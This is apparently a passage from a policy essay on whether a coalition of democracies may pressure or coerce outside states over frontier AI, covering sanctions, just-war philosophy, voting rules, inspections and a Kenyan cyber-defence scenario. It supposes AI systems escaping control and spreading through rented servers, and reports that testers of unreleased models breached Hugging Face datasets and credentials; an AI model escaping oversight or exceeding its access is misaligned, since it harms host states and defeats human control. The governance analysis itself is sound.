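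Rich democracies refuse inspections too. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, recalls that in 2001 the United States rejected a draft system for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, ending years of negotiation. Ryan's broader objection to Amodei's plan is that inspectors need to see where the risks are, and a closed group can most easily inspect its own members. This matters less while many of the most capable laboratories are American, but a coalition of democracies would still be unable to see inside the Chinese ones.

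Retaliation through mineral exports has already affected the controls themselves. On 2 December 2024 Washington tightened its chip rules, and the next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In November 2025 Beijing suspended its much broader rare-earth rule. In return, Washington suspended a rule that extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms, trading a restriction that officials had defended on security grounds for access to magnets. Smaller mineral producers could try the same, but probably only once. According to the Stanford memo, such leverage loses value when used, because buyers start looking for other suppliers.

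Many outside states would turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. After the June 2026 order against Anthropic, Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, told Axios that much of the world would now prefer Chinese open-weight models, "at least on the margin". Washington could not easily prevent this. Geo News' *Choosing sides in the AI race* (2026) points out that inspectors can locate a Chinese company's telephone equipment, but anyone can copy and alter a downloaded model without moving anything across a border.

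Most of this use is harmless. When an Indonesian school switches to a Chinese model, an American company loses a sale, but nobody is endangered. Downloaded models are a safety problem because developers cannot recall them or see what people do with them, and users can remove their safeguards. Every switch like the school's also weakens the coalition's threat to cut off access (see the last row of the table on compliance).

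### Where coercion would probably be enough

Coercion is most likely to work when the coalition wants a state to stop doing something visible and does not need its help afterwards. The resale of advanced chips is a good example, because a data centre in Malaysia or the Emirates could not easily replace the chips. When the Abu Dhabi company G42 gave up Chinese hardware to get American chips, it hardly mattered whether its managers thought the demand was legitimate.

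A coalition could also stop most small countries from training the largest models by refusing to supply the hardware. This would work even if every outside government considered it unjust, at least until China had chips to spare for export.

The sanctions Hufbauer counted as successful lasted 4.4 years on average, which is far too slow if AI equal to "a country of geniuses" is a year or two away. Refusing to ship chips takes effect at once because nobody has to change their mind. In a short emergency, such as an AI spreading through rented servers, threatening to cut off a host country might also get results within hours, though it would cause resentment later.

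Such demands become harder to enforce as they multiply. Geo News describes reports in August 2026 that Washington was drafting a ban on new Chinese optical transceivers, components that carry data inside data centres. Washington was also pressing the Netherlands to further restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines, and the Dutch government objected to American legislation on the subject. A partner that lost little by giving up Chinese AI chips may resist replacing half the parts in its data centres as well.

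Economic pressure alone would probably fail to stop a Chinese project that China's leaders considered vital. China is an autocracy and an antagonist with a large industry of its own, which puts it among the worst targets for sanctions in Hufbauer's data. Pressure would also be a poor way to get incident reports, even from small and friendly countries, because a government that doesn't report an escaped AI agent risks no penalty until somebody else finds the agent.

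## When does a shared danger outweigh a state's claim to be left alone?

A coalition might be able to make an outside state comply without having the right to do so. Whether it has that right depends on why states have a claim to be left alone. Political philosophers have mostly discussed this by asking when other countries may rescue people from a tyrannical government. An AI that escaped control would endanger those other countries too, so some of the philosophers' arguments fit this case badly.

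### Why leave a bad government alone?

Michael Walzer's *The Moral Standing of States* (1980) gives the best-known modern defence of non-intervention. Walzer starts from the people, who are bound together by a shared history, and treats the government as only their instrument. He argues that foreigners have not lived that history and cannot tell how far the people accept the way they are ruled, so they must presume a "fit" between a community and its government and expect citizens to resist an invasion.

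Under this presumption, foreigners must act as if a government were legitimate, even if they disapprove of it. Its citizens may still consider it illegitimate and rebel. Their right to rebel includes a right to wait, and a foreign army takes that choice away. In Nicaragua, the Sandinista rebels lost a first campaign against the Somoza dictatorship in 1978 and won a second in 1979. In between, they had to bargain with other Nicaraguans for support and commit themselves to a particular kind of government. Walzer argues that a foreign rescue in 1978 would have cut this bargaining short and let the rescuer choose the kind of government.

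Walzer also imagines that Algeria is a repressive religious dictatorship and that the Swedish government has a chemical that would turn every Algerian into a social democrat. Nobody would die or feel any loss. He is certain that Sweden should not put the chemical in the water, because the religion and politics it would erase belong to the Algerians. Amodei's AI adviser for dissidents is milder, since a user can ignore its advice.

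Walzer allows foreign intervention in three cases: to help a nation that is fighting to break away from a larger state, to counter another power's intervention in a civil war, and to stop massacre, enslavement or mass expulsion. He also does not rule out all diplomatic and economic pressure, so his argument gives a state a much stronger objection to an invasion than to a chip embargo.

In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued on more practical grounds that free institutions imposed from outside would not last, because people who had not won their own freedom would not know how to keep it. The collapse of the Afghan republic in 2021, as American troops left, supports his view, but West Germany and Japan stayed democratic after foreign occupation.

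Mill, who had worked for the East India Company for 35 years, limited his rule to an "equal community of nations, like Christian Europe" and left out peoples he called barbarians. His rule would not have protected most of the states now outside the coalitions, although his reasoning about freedom applies to them as well as to Europeans. That reasoning is relevant to a coalition that wants to spread democracy, but hardly to one that wants to switch off a data centre, because a shutdown doesn't require local people to sustain a new system afterwards.

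### Can an oppressive state borrow its people's right?

Walzer was answering four critics, Charles Beitz, Gerald Doppelt, David Luban and Richard Wasserstrom, who complained that he had started from individual rights and ended up protecting the states that violate them. Luban distinguished a "horizontal" contract, in which people bind themselves to one another, from a "vertical" one between people and their rulers. A nation can exist without having authorized its government, so a dictator who claims the nation's right to be left alone is claiming a right that the nation never gave him.

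Doppelt asked why a civil war should count as self-determination when it merely shows which side has more guns. Walzer replied that soldiers and policemen come from families and villages, and will not fight long for a regime with no social support. That answer was reasonable in 1980, but it would be weaker if a government could watch and police its people with AI, because it would need fewer willing soldiers.

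In a further reply, *The Romance of the Nation State*, Luban called the unified nation a myth that hides class conflict and repression. He would let outsiders breach sovereignty to protect basic rights to security and subsistence. The philosopher McMahan accepts that self-determination matters but thinks people hold different ideals of it, which leads him to a rule that permits more intervention than Walzer's.

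Beitz (2009) notes in *The Moral Standing of States Revisited* that Walzer also uses "fit" in three ways: as something outsiders must presume, as the standard of legitimacy, and as a fact that can hold even when a state is objectively illegitimate.

Walzer's critics are right that rulers have no claim to be left alone apart from their people's. But it does not follow that neighbouring states may decide for those people. Walzer points out that rights determine who gets to decide, and his critics never explained why foreign officials should be the ones to do so.

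Beitz also argued that states now depend on one another too much to count as separate political arenas. Walzer answered that local politics still decides most of what happens in a country. He was probably right about Nicaragua, but an AI that copied itself through foreign networks would affect people who had no part in the politics of the country it came from.

### From a state's own people to everyone else

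A different tradition makes sovereignty depend on how a state uses it. In *Sovereignty as Responsibility*, Deng, Kimaro and colleagues (1996) argued that a state must answer both to its own people and to outsiders. They were writing about African civil wars in which governments had left victims unprotected. Their idea helped lead to the responsibility to protect, the doctrine governments later invoked over Libya.

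Luban (2018), in *R2H and the Prospects For Peace*, argues that states also have a "responsibility to humanity" for the risks they impose on everyone, because pandemics, climate change and cheap hacking tools cross borders even if every government respects its own citizens' rights. He borrows a comparison from the legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti, in which sovereignty used to be like owning a large estate behind a river and is now like owning a small flat in a building with 200 families. The flat's owner may still paint the walls any colour, but should not endanger the neighbours by storing petrol in the kitchen.

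Benvenisti (2013), in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, writes that a state has minimal duties to consider foreigners' interests, give those its policies affect a voice in its decisions, and accommodate them when it loses nothing by doing so. In a catastrophe it may have to accept some loss. He insists that these duties restrain powerful states and do not license them to intervene. The International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, as Benvenisti (2026) notes in *Trustees of Humanity*, though it was discussing duties to future generations, not AI.

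Governments have resisted much smaller exceptions to non-interference. When Myanmar refused international aid after a cyclone in 2008, France asked the Security Council to compel the country to accept it. Luban writes that China, Russia and South Africa led the opposition, and the Council declined. That disaster had already happened, whereas an AI coalition would have to act on a forecast of catastrophe.

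The extension convincingly supports the claim that a state creating the risk owes other people an explanation and reasonable precautions, but it is less convincing as permission for a coalition to enforce that duty. Luban himself expects the usual response to a violation to be legal and political, not military.

### A training run that might escape

Suppose a country outside the coalition hosts a four-month training run for a very large model. The coalition's scientists think the model has a 5 per cent chance of escaping human control and causing a catastrophe. The host's scientists put the chance at 0.1 per cent. The coalition could disable the data centre over a network, but this would probably black out a nearby city.

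Walzer's presumption of fit does little to protect the run, because foreigners who are poorly placed to judge Algerian religion may still know as much as the host about whether engineers can control a model. But none of his three exceptions covers the case, since all of them concern violence inside a country. *Just and Unjust Wars*, the 1977 book his critics were attacking, allows a threatened state to strike first if an enemy intends harm and is actively preparing it, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger. The host does not meet the first condition, because it intends no harm. Dropping that condition might be reasonable for an accident that could kill everyone, but it would also remove one of the main limits on preventive attacks.

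Luban's 1980 formula gives the coalition the most freedom to act. It permits war in defence of basic rights if the harm is proportionate, and an escaped AI would threaten the security of people everywhere. The formula would apply equally to a democratic host. But whether the blackout is proportionate depends almost entirely on whose estimate is right.

On the view that sovereignty carries a responsibility to humanity, the host should hear the coalition's concerns and show its evidence. Refusing would weaken its complaint about interference. The coalition should also hear from the people who would lose their electricity.

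Whether a shared danger outweighs a state's objection depends on how likely the danger is as well as how bad it would be. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that no aim could justify AI development that ended in human extinction. That is hard to dispute, but the host state denies that its training run would end that way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often inaccurate. In a 2023 survey cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 38 per cent of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI outperforms people at everything. The rest put the chance lower, so an honest host could easily disagree with the coalition.

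The coalition's voting rule also affects how many mistakes it makes. Suppose it has five members, each with a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a safe run dangerous and a 70 per cent chance of recognizing a dangerous one. If they judge independently, the results are as follows.

| Members who must agree | Chance of stopping a safe run | Chance of stopping a dangerous run |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 41% | 99.8% |
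| At least three | 0.9% | 84% |
| All five | 0.001% | 17% |

If one run in a hundred is dangerous, a coalition that lets any member act alone will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time when it stops a run. If three members must agree, it will be wrong about half the time, but it will miss 16 per cent of the dangerous runs. Someone who thinks a single miss could end civilization may prefer to let any member act alone, but they should admit that nearly every country stopped under that rule will have been doing nothing dangerous. Members who share intelligence, as the United States and Britain did over Iraq, will tend to make the same mistakes, so requiring more votes protects outsiders less than the table suggests.

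### When the coalition runs the same risk

The host state could point out that the coalition's own companies are also training very large models. Amodei has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 per cent. That estimate covers AI development as a whole, not a single training run, but it is at least as high as the kind of risk for which the coalition would cut power to a city in another country.

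The coalition may even have helped cause the run it fears. Patell and Guest warn that foreign governments might develop AI more recklessly to keep up with the United States.

AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends threats against superintelligence projects as self-defence, rejecting the complaint by Iskander Rehman and colleagues that such threats are "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) at least apply the idea to *any* state's bid for dominance. If a coalition argues that a 5 per cent risk is enough to justify sabotaging a project in an outside state, it would have to accept that the state may sabotage the coalition's data centres for the same reason.

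The coalition might answer that its laboratories are more careful. That could be true, but the host has as much reason to doubt it as the coalition has to doubt the host's scientists. A better answer is that the danger remains even if the coalition is being hypocritical, and the coalition may still be justified in acting to stop it.

That answer works when everyone can see the danger. When the danger is in dispute, the coalition's own behaviour is evidence of what it believes. If it thought a 5 per cent risk intolerable, it would presumably stop any of its own training runs that were equally risky. A coalition that continues them looks more like a competitor than a protector, even if it is sincere.

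The draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* largely avoids this charge because its limits would also bind the United States and China. It would ban new training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Developers in both countries have already trained models above the higher limit.

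### One run, or every run after it

If the coalition disabled a data centre once, the host would lose a model, some money and perhaps several days of electricity, but its laws and government would stay as they were. A permanent right to inspect every data centre and veto every project would give foreigners a share in governing the country, which is much closer to what Walzer wanted to prevent. The coalition therefore needs a much better reason for permanent control than for a single act, even if that control never harms anyone.

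In practice, a single attack on a site is hard to separate from permanent control over the host state, because the host can rebuild. If the coalition disables the site each time, the host ends up under permanent control without anyone having agreed to it. A negotiated limit with a review date might then intrude less than repeated attacks that were each supposed to be the only one.

Walzer also warns that if one authority governed the whole world brutally, nobody would have anywhere to flee or any example of a different kind of politics. AI rules need not go nearly that far, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* envisages a halt that might last decades, long enough for a child born under the rules to grow up without any say in them.

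### Do autocracies have standing to complain?

If the host is an autocracy that has never held a free election, it cannot claim to know that its people support the training run. When it objects to a foreign service that lets its citizens read banned news, it is defending its power over them rather than any right they hold. These points support only part of the argument that a government that never consults its own people cannot complain when nobody consults it.

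Luban argues that despotic states remain protected from military attack but cannot invoke sovereignty against lesser pressure, such as exclusion from the benefits of cooperation. On this view, a coalition needs less justification to deny an autocracy chips than to disable its computers.

But the strength of the coalition's evidence about the training run does not depend on who asks to see it. And a nurse in the city that loses its electricity has a complaint of her own, separate from the government's. She chose neither her government nor the coalition, and foreigners put her patients at risk without asking her. That risk is one answer to Wasserstrom's question of how an attack aimed narrowly at an oppressive government could take anything more from people who already lacked their rights.

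She might also think the training run was reckless and blame her own government for exposing her to it. That wouldn't invalidate her complaint against the coalition, and the coalition cannot answer that complaint by pointing out that her rulers are dictators. The duty to consider foreigners that Benvenisti describes covers every individual whom a policy might affect, so the coalition would owe her reasons even if it owed her president none.

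### Is any unequal rule domination?

Outside states could make the opposite mistake and treat every unequal rule as domination. Philosophers such as Philip Pettit define domination as living under someone else's power to interfere at will, even if they never use it, so a slave with a kind master is still dominated. This explains why the American order of June 2026 alarmed Canadians although it lasted only 18 days. They learned from it that Washington could cut them off whenever it chose.

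By this definition, though, the problem is power that nobody can check, and a rule can treat people or states unequally without giving anyone such power. Only licensed pilots may fly airliners, for example, and passengers do not feel dominated. A limit on the largest training runs would burden countries with enormous data centres and hardly affect Laos, which has no such runs.

A rule can also apply equally to all members and still let some dominate others. The limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would cover every member, but at first only the United States and China would sit on the council that governs the agreement. Requiring few governments to approve changes is meant to let the rules adapt quickly, which may be sensible for a fast-moving technology. But Brazil could join and comply, and the two council governments could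 then change the limits without its consent.

Brazil would still be dominated if the coalition left everyone alone. A state that trains a model that might escape is making a decision about the lives of other people, who have no way to contest it. American and Chinese laboratories already have that kind of power over Brazilians, and they would keep it if no coalition formed.

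## What could a coalition change to reduce resistance, and at what cost?

A coalition could remove some of these grievances by changing how it admits members, shares its tools and checks its own laboratories. Every change would have a drawback, usually a loss of speed, secrecy or freedom to act.

### Admit outsiders later, or start with them?

Amodei would begin with like-minded democracies and admit other countries as they met the coalition's standards. Ryan, a former United Nations official, replied in June 2026 that a closed coalition would lack verification and legitimacy. Its members could not monitor all the places where the risks are, and states are unlikely to cooperate with rules they did not help shape. He pointed out that developing countries appear in the plan only as recipients of benefits. Yet many of them are badly exposed because their hospitals could not cope with a surge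 of patients and their essential services have weak cyber defences.

Ryan proposed four steps:

1. The UN General Assembly should open talks on how to verify what advanced AI developers are doing, before the next major leap in capability.
2. The states most exposed to biological and cyber risks should have a central part in setting standards for testing and reporting.
3. Governments should use their experience of arms control to design checks that work even between rivals who distrust each other.
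4. A body with legitimacy beyond any single coalition should have the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and, where necessary, restrict them.

Amodei and Ryan both want binding tests and, eventually, worldwide participation, but they differ over when outsiders get any influence. If Kenya joined Amodei's coalition late, companies would already have built their products around the founders' tests. Ryan cites the nuclear treaty as an arrangement designed for rivals as well as friends, but the comparison only partly supports his case, because the two superpowers wrote most of the treaty.

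Ryan also raises a serious difficulty with his own plan, the failure of the biological weapons talks in 2001. American officials said then that inspections would not catch cheats and could expose defence and commercial secrets. AI companies could object to inspection on the same grounds. Ryan concludes that governments should start designing better checks now. That is sensible, but governments would still need some protection in the meantime, and a small coalition could provide it sooner.

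### Published rules and a vote on the tests

If the coalition published its conditions for joining, outsiders would have less reason to complain that it admits friends and excludes rivals as it pleases. Amodei's plan for domestic regulation would let a government block an AI model only for specific dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), with safeguards against political favouritism. A coalition could similarly limit its entry conditions to matters such as chip security, independent testing and incident reports.

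This would mean dropping Amodei's condition that members not use AI for repression, so a police state with secure data centres could qualify. Some democracies would find that unacceptable. The conditions would mean little if the coalition waived them for a valuable partner, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did for India, or if it refused China even after China had met them.

Fixed conditions also go out of date. Amodei describes this problem with Anthropic's safety policy, where requirements that turn out to matter little can easily take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort while the company discovers serious risks it never listed. A coalition could review its conditions every six months, but a country that had spent a year meeting them might then find that they had changed.

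A coalition can publish its rules and invite outsiders to meetings without giving them a part in writing those rules. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kenya, India, Brazil, Egypt and South Korea took part in discussions at the G7 summit in Évian, but only the G7's own members adopted its declarations.

Even a vote can give outside states very little influence. Suppose a board of nine coalition members and six outside states sets the tests for advanced models. If a simple majority of eight is enough, the coalition can pass anything alone, and the outsiders' votes matter only when at least two members disagree with the rest. If the board needs ten votes, the coalition must persuade at least one outsider, and the six together can block a test. No single outsider can block one, which limits the damage one hostile government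 could cause.

If outsiders had real votes, they would change the coalition's priorities. Before the UN's Geneva meeting on AI in July 2026, the organizers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. An outside government might therefore approve a test for rogue AI only in return for money or training. The coalition could reasonably agree to this, but the bargaining would take time. The coalition would have to keep urgent decisions out of the process, and outsiders would want those decisions to lapse unless the full board confirmed them.

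### Help without strings, and access that lasts

Some outsiders object that the coalition's protection comes unasked and with political conditions. The coalition could respond by supplying defensive tools to any government that requested them, regardless of its elections or WAICO membership. It could still require the recipient to guard the tools properly, since that is a security condition. This would be close to what governments told the UN they wanted most. Indonesia's dispute over influenza samples also ended in a framework that promised benefits by contract.

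The main drawback of sharing the model more widely is the risk that criminals steal it. Suppose each recipient has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of losing control of the model in a given year. With 50 recipients, the chance of at least one loss is about 22 per cent. With 200, roughly the number Anthropic's Glasswing programme reached in June 2026, it is about 63 per cent. The coalition could reduce the risk by keeping the model to itself and sending each country a list of flaws in the software it submitted. But each country would then have to show foreigners its code and reveal exactly where it was weak.

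Guaranteed access would address the fear of an American "kill switch". After Washington's order against Anthropic's Fable model, many members of Pax Silica wanted reassurance that they would keep access to the best American models, according to Tanner and colleagues. A contract could require 90 days' notice before any withdrawal and let a country keep an older model running on its own computers in the meantime.

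In a memo, Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance suggests that the United States could offer assured access in exchange for commitments on safety and security, but doubts that many countries would accept. They often do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner, and one president's promise may not bind the next. The bargain also works best for countries that have something Washington wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy, while a country like Laos would have little to offer.

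If the coalition discovered on the first day of the notice period that a model could help people make a pathogen, it would have to break its promise or leave the model running. An emergency exception could deal with this if it shut the model down for everyone, including the coalition's own citizens, so that officials would hesitate to use the exception as a bargaining tool. A thief could still copy the older model from a foreign computer and remove its safeguards. A coalition should therefore guarantee local copies only of models whose theft it could tolerate.

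### Letting outsiders into the laboratories

Allowing inspections of its own laboratories would help the coalition answer the charge that it runs the same risks it forbids to others. Accepting them would also be a sacrifice that signals good intentions. Present arrangements fall well short of this. Under an American executive order of June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the federal government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, and officials use a classified process to decide which models are covered. The order gives foreign governments no access.

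They have some reason to want it. Tanner and colleagues report that at a Brookings discussion in July, one participant was alarmed that OpenAI researchers testing unreleased models had breached internal datasets and credentials at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an encouraging precedent. West Germany, Japan and other countries complained in the 1960s that inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not American companies. In December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American nuclear sites to international inspectors too, except those with direct national security significance. The United States gave up little, since everyone already knew it had nuclear weapons, but the offer made the treaty easier for its allies to accept.

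The coalition could let outside states inspect its AI laboratories, but this would put trade secrets at risk. An inspector who learned how a laboratory trained its best model could take the method to a competitor, and the method might be worth more than the model. To reduce this risk, inspectors could check the size of training runs, watch safety tests and read security records without copying the model or seeing how it was trained. The coalition might also prefer Brazilian or Swiss inspectors to Chinese ones. China would then have to decide whether it trusted Brazil or Switzerland, and whether inspectors with such limited access could detect a hidden project.

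### A United Nations mandate

A UN mandate would most directly answer the complaint that nobody authorized the coalition to act. But in the Security Council, China would probably veto action against a Chinese project, and the United States could veto action against an American one. The General Assembly has no veto, but its resolutions on such matters are only recommendations.

A UN Security Council mandate does not settle every argument. South Africa voted for the Libya resolution and later objected to how it was used. An expiry date would help. If the Council had to renew a mandate every three months, governments that felt deceived could end the operation by refusing to vote for renewal. But a coalition might then have to stop before it had finished disabling a dangerous system.

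Chesterman adds that governments usually build major international institutions only after a crisis. The world wars led to the League of Nations and the UN, and the International Atomic Energy Agency followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He found "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious on AI at the UN's 2024 Summit of the Future. A UN expert group on autonomous weapons has met every year since 2017 and still disagrees about how to define them. The states most able to deploy these weapons have tended to be the least willing to accept even non-binding limits.

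### What the wider forums have produced

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The series had begun in Britain in 2023 as a meeting on AI safety, but according to Chesterman, India emphasized AI's impact and the distribution of its benefits among nations. This time a developing country chose the agenda, which gave it more influence than attending a summit hosted by another country. More than 80 countries and international organizations, including the United States and China, endorsed the closing declaration, but it was voluntary and gave nobody the power to inspect or stop anything.

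The UN has been more inclusive. Its new scientific panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions, and its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. In its first report, the panel found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, leaving roughly 10 per cent for all other countries. The panel also warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. But its chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicize the panel's evidence.

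The panel presented the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, the first AI forum to bring together all 193 UN members. The United States sent an adviser, who spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth. Tanner and colleagues report that several experts at the Brookings discussion were pleased with the meeting, and that more than one considered it the first real chance for Global South governments to shape AI governance. Others found it abstract. The dialogue makes no binding decisions, and its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

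The ten months between the two sessions is a long wait. The panel estimated that the software tasks AI agents can handle double in size every four to seven months, so they would grow roughly three- to sixfold in that time. Chesterman defends starting with wide participation and shallow obligations by noting that human rights rules began the same way. But those rules took decades to gain much force, far longer than Amodei expects AI to allow.

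### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have made decisions faster, with no other states taking part. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September they set up a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. The White House announced that both sides would call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still calls it AI.

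Before the next summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Rivals can therefore at least discuss testing without first joining the same coalition.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi and President Biden had made a similar commitment in 2024, but only about the use of nuclear weapons. Neither side has explained how the new understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

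Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries' data centres, AsiaOne reported. A data centre owner in Malaysia could lose customers under that measure, although Malaysia had no part in the talks. The US and China could make their incident channel more useful to outsiders by promising to pass warnings on to any country in danger. That promise would have little downside for them, except when a warning revealed how one of them had learned of the incident.

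### One cyber-defence programme, offered in two ways

Suppose 1,000 servers in Kenya's hospitals, power companies and payment systems have a newly discovered flaw. A coalition that does not include Kenya has an AI tool that can repair them. The numbers below are illustrative.

In the imposed version, coalition engineers enter the servers without asking Kenya and repair 700 of the 1,000 within a week, but they cannot reach the other 300. They then inform the Kenyan government and demand its network records, threatening to cut off its access to American AI models if it refuses. Kenya cites the African Union's rule against unauthorized entry, blocks the engineers and starts moving some systems to Chinese suppliers. When the next flaw appears, Kenya's own staff can repair only 40 servers a week.

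In the version where the coalition seeks consent, the two sides negotiate for eight weeks, during which nobody repairs any servers. They agree that Kenyan engineers will install the repairs with the coalition's help, that both sides will share information about attacks, and that the coalition will give 90 days' notice before withdrawing. The engineers then repair 180 servers a week for five weeks. When another flaw appears, they already know how to use the tool and repair 800 servers in the first week, leaving the other 200 vulnerable.

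The table counts server-weeks over the 13 weeks after each discovery. A server-week is one server left vulnerable for one week. Under the imposed programme, 1,000 servers are vulnerable for the first week and 300 for the next twelve, a total of 4,600 server-weeks.

| | Imposed | By consent |
|---|---|---|
| First flaw | 4,600 | 11,200 |
| Second flaw | 9,880 | 3,400 |
| Total after two flaws | 14,480 | 14,600 |
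| Third flaw | 9,880 | 3,400 |
| Total after three flaws | 24,360 | 18,000 |

The imposed programme is much better in a single emergency. After two flaws the programmes are almost level, and after three the consent-based programme is well ahead. That lead depends on Kenya shutting the engineers out. If Kenya grudgingly let them return each time, the imposed programme would stay ahead, with 13,800 server-weeks after three flaws.

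Kenya's resentment would also affect what it told the coalition. Suppose Kenya later finds an escaped AI agent on its network, and reporting it would cause 5 units of embarrassment and disruption. If the coalition had imposed the programme, Kenya would expect a benefit of 1 from reporting, its resentment of the rule would subtract 2, and it would face a 20 per cent chance of a penalty of 10 for staying silent. Its incentive to report would be 1 − 2 + (0.2 × 10) = 1, which is less than 5, so it would stay silent. If Kenya had consented to the programme, it would expect help worth 4 and value the agreement at 2. Its incentive would then be 6 even without the threat of a penalty, so it would report the agent.

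The eight-week delay remains the best argument for imposing the programme. Kenya could shorten the delay in later emergencies by agreeing in advance to let coalition engineers enter certain servers if its officials do not answer a request within six hours. Liberia accepted a similar arrangement for boarding its ships, with a two-hour limit. But the coalition would have to negotiate this before it knew of any flaw, when Kenya would have less reason to hurry and could ask for more in return.
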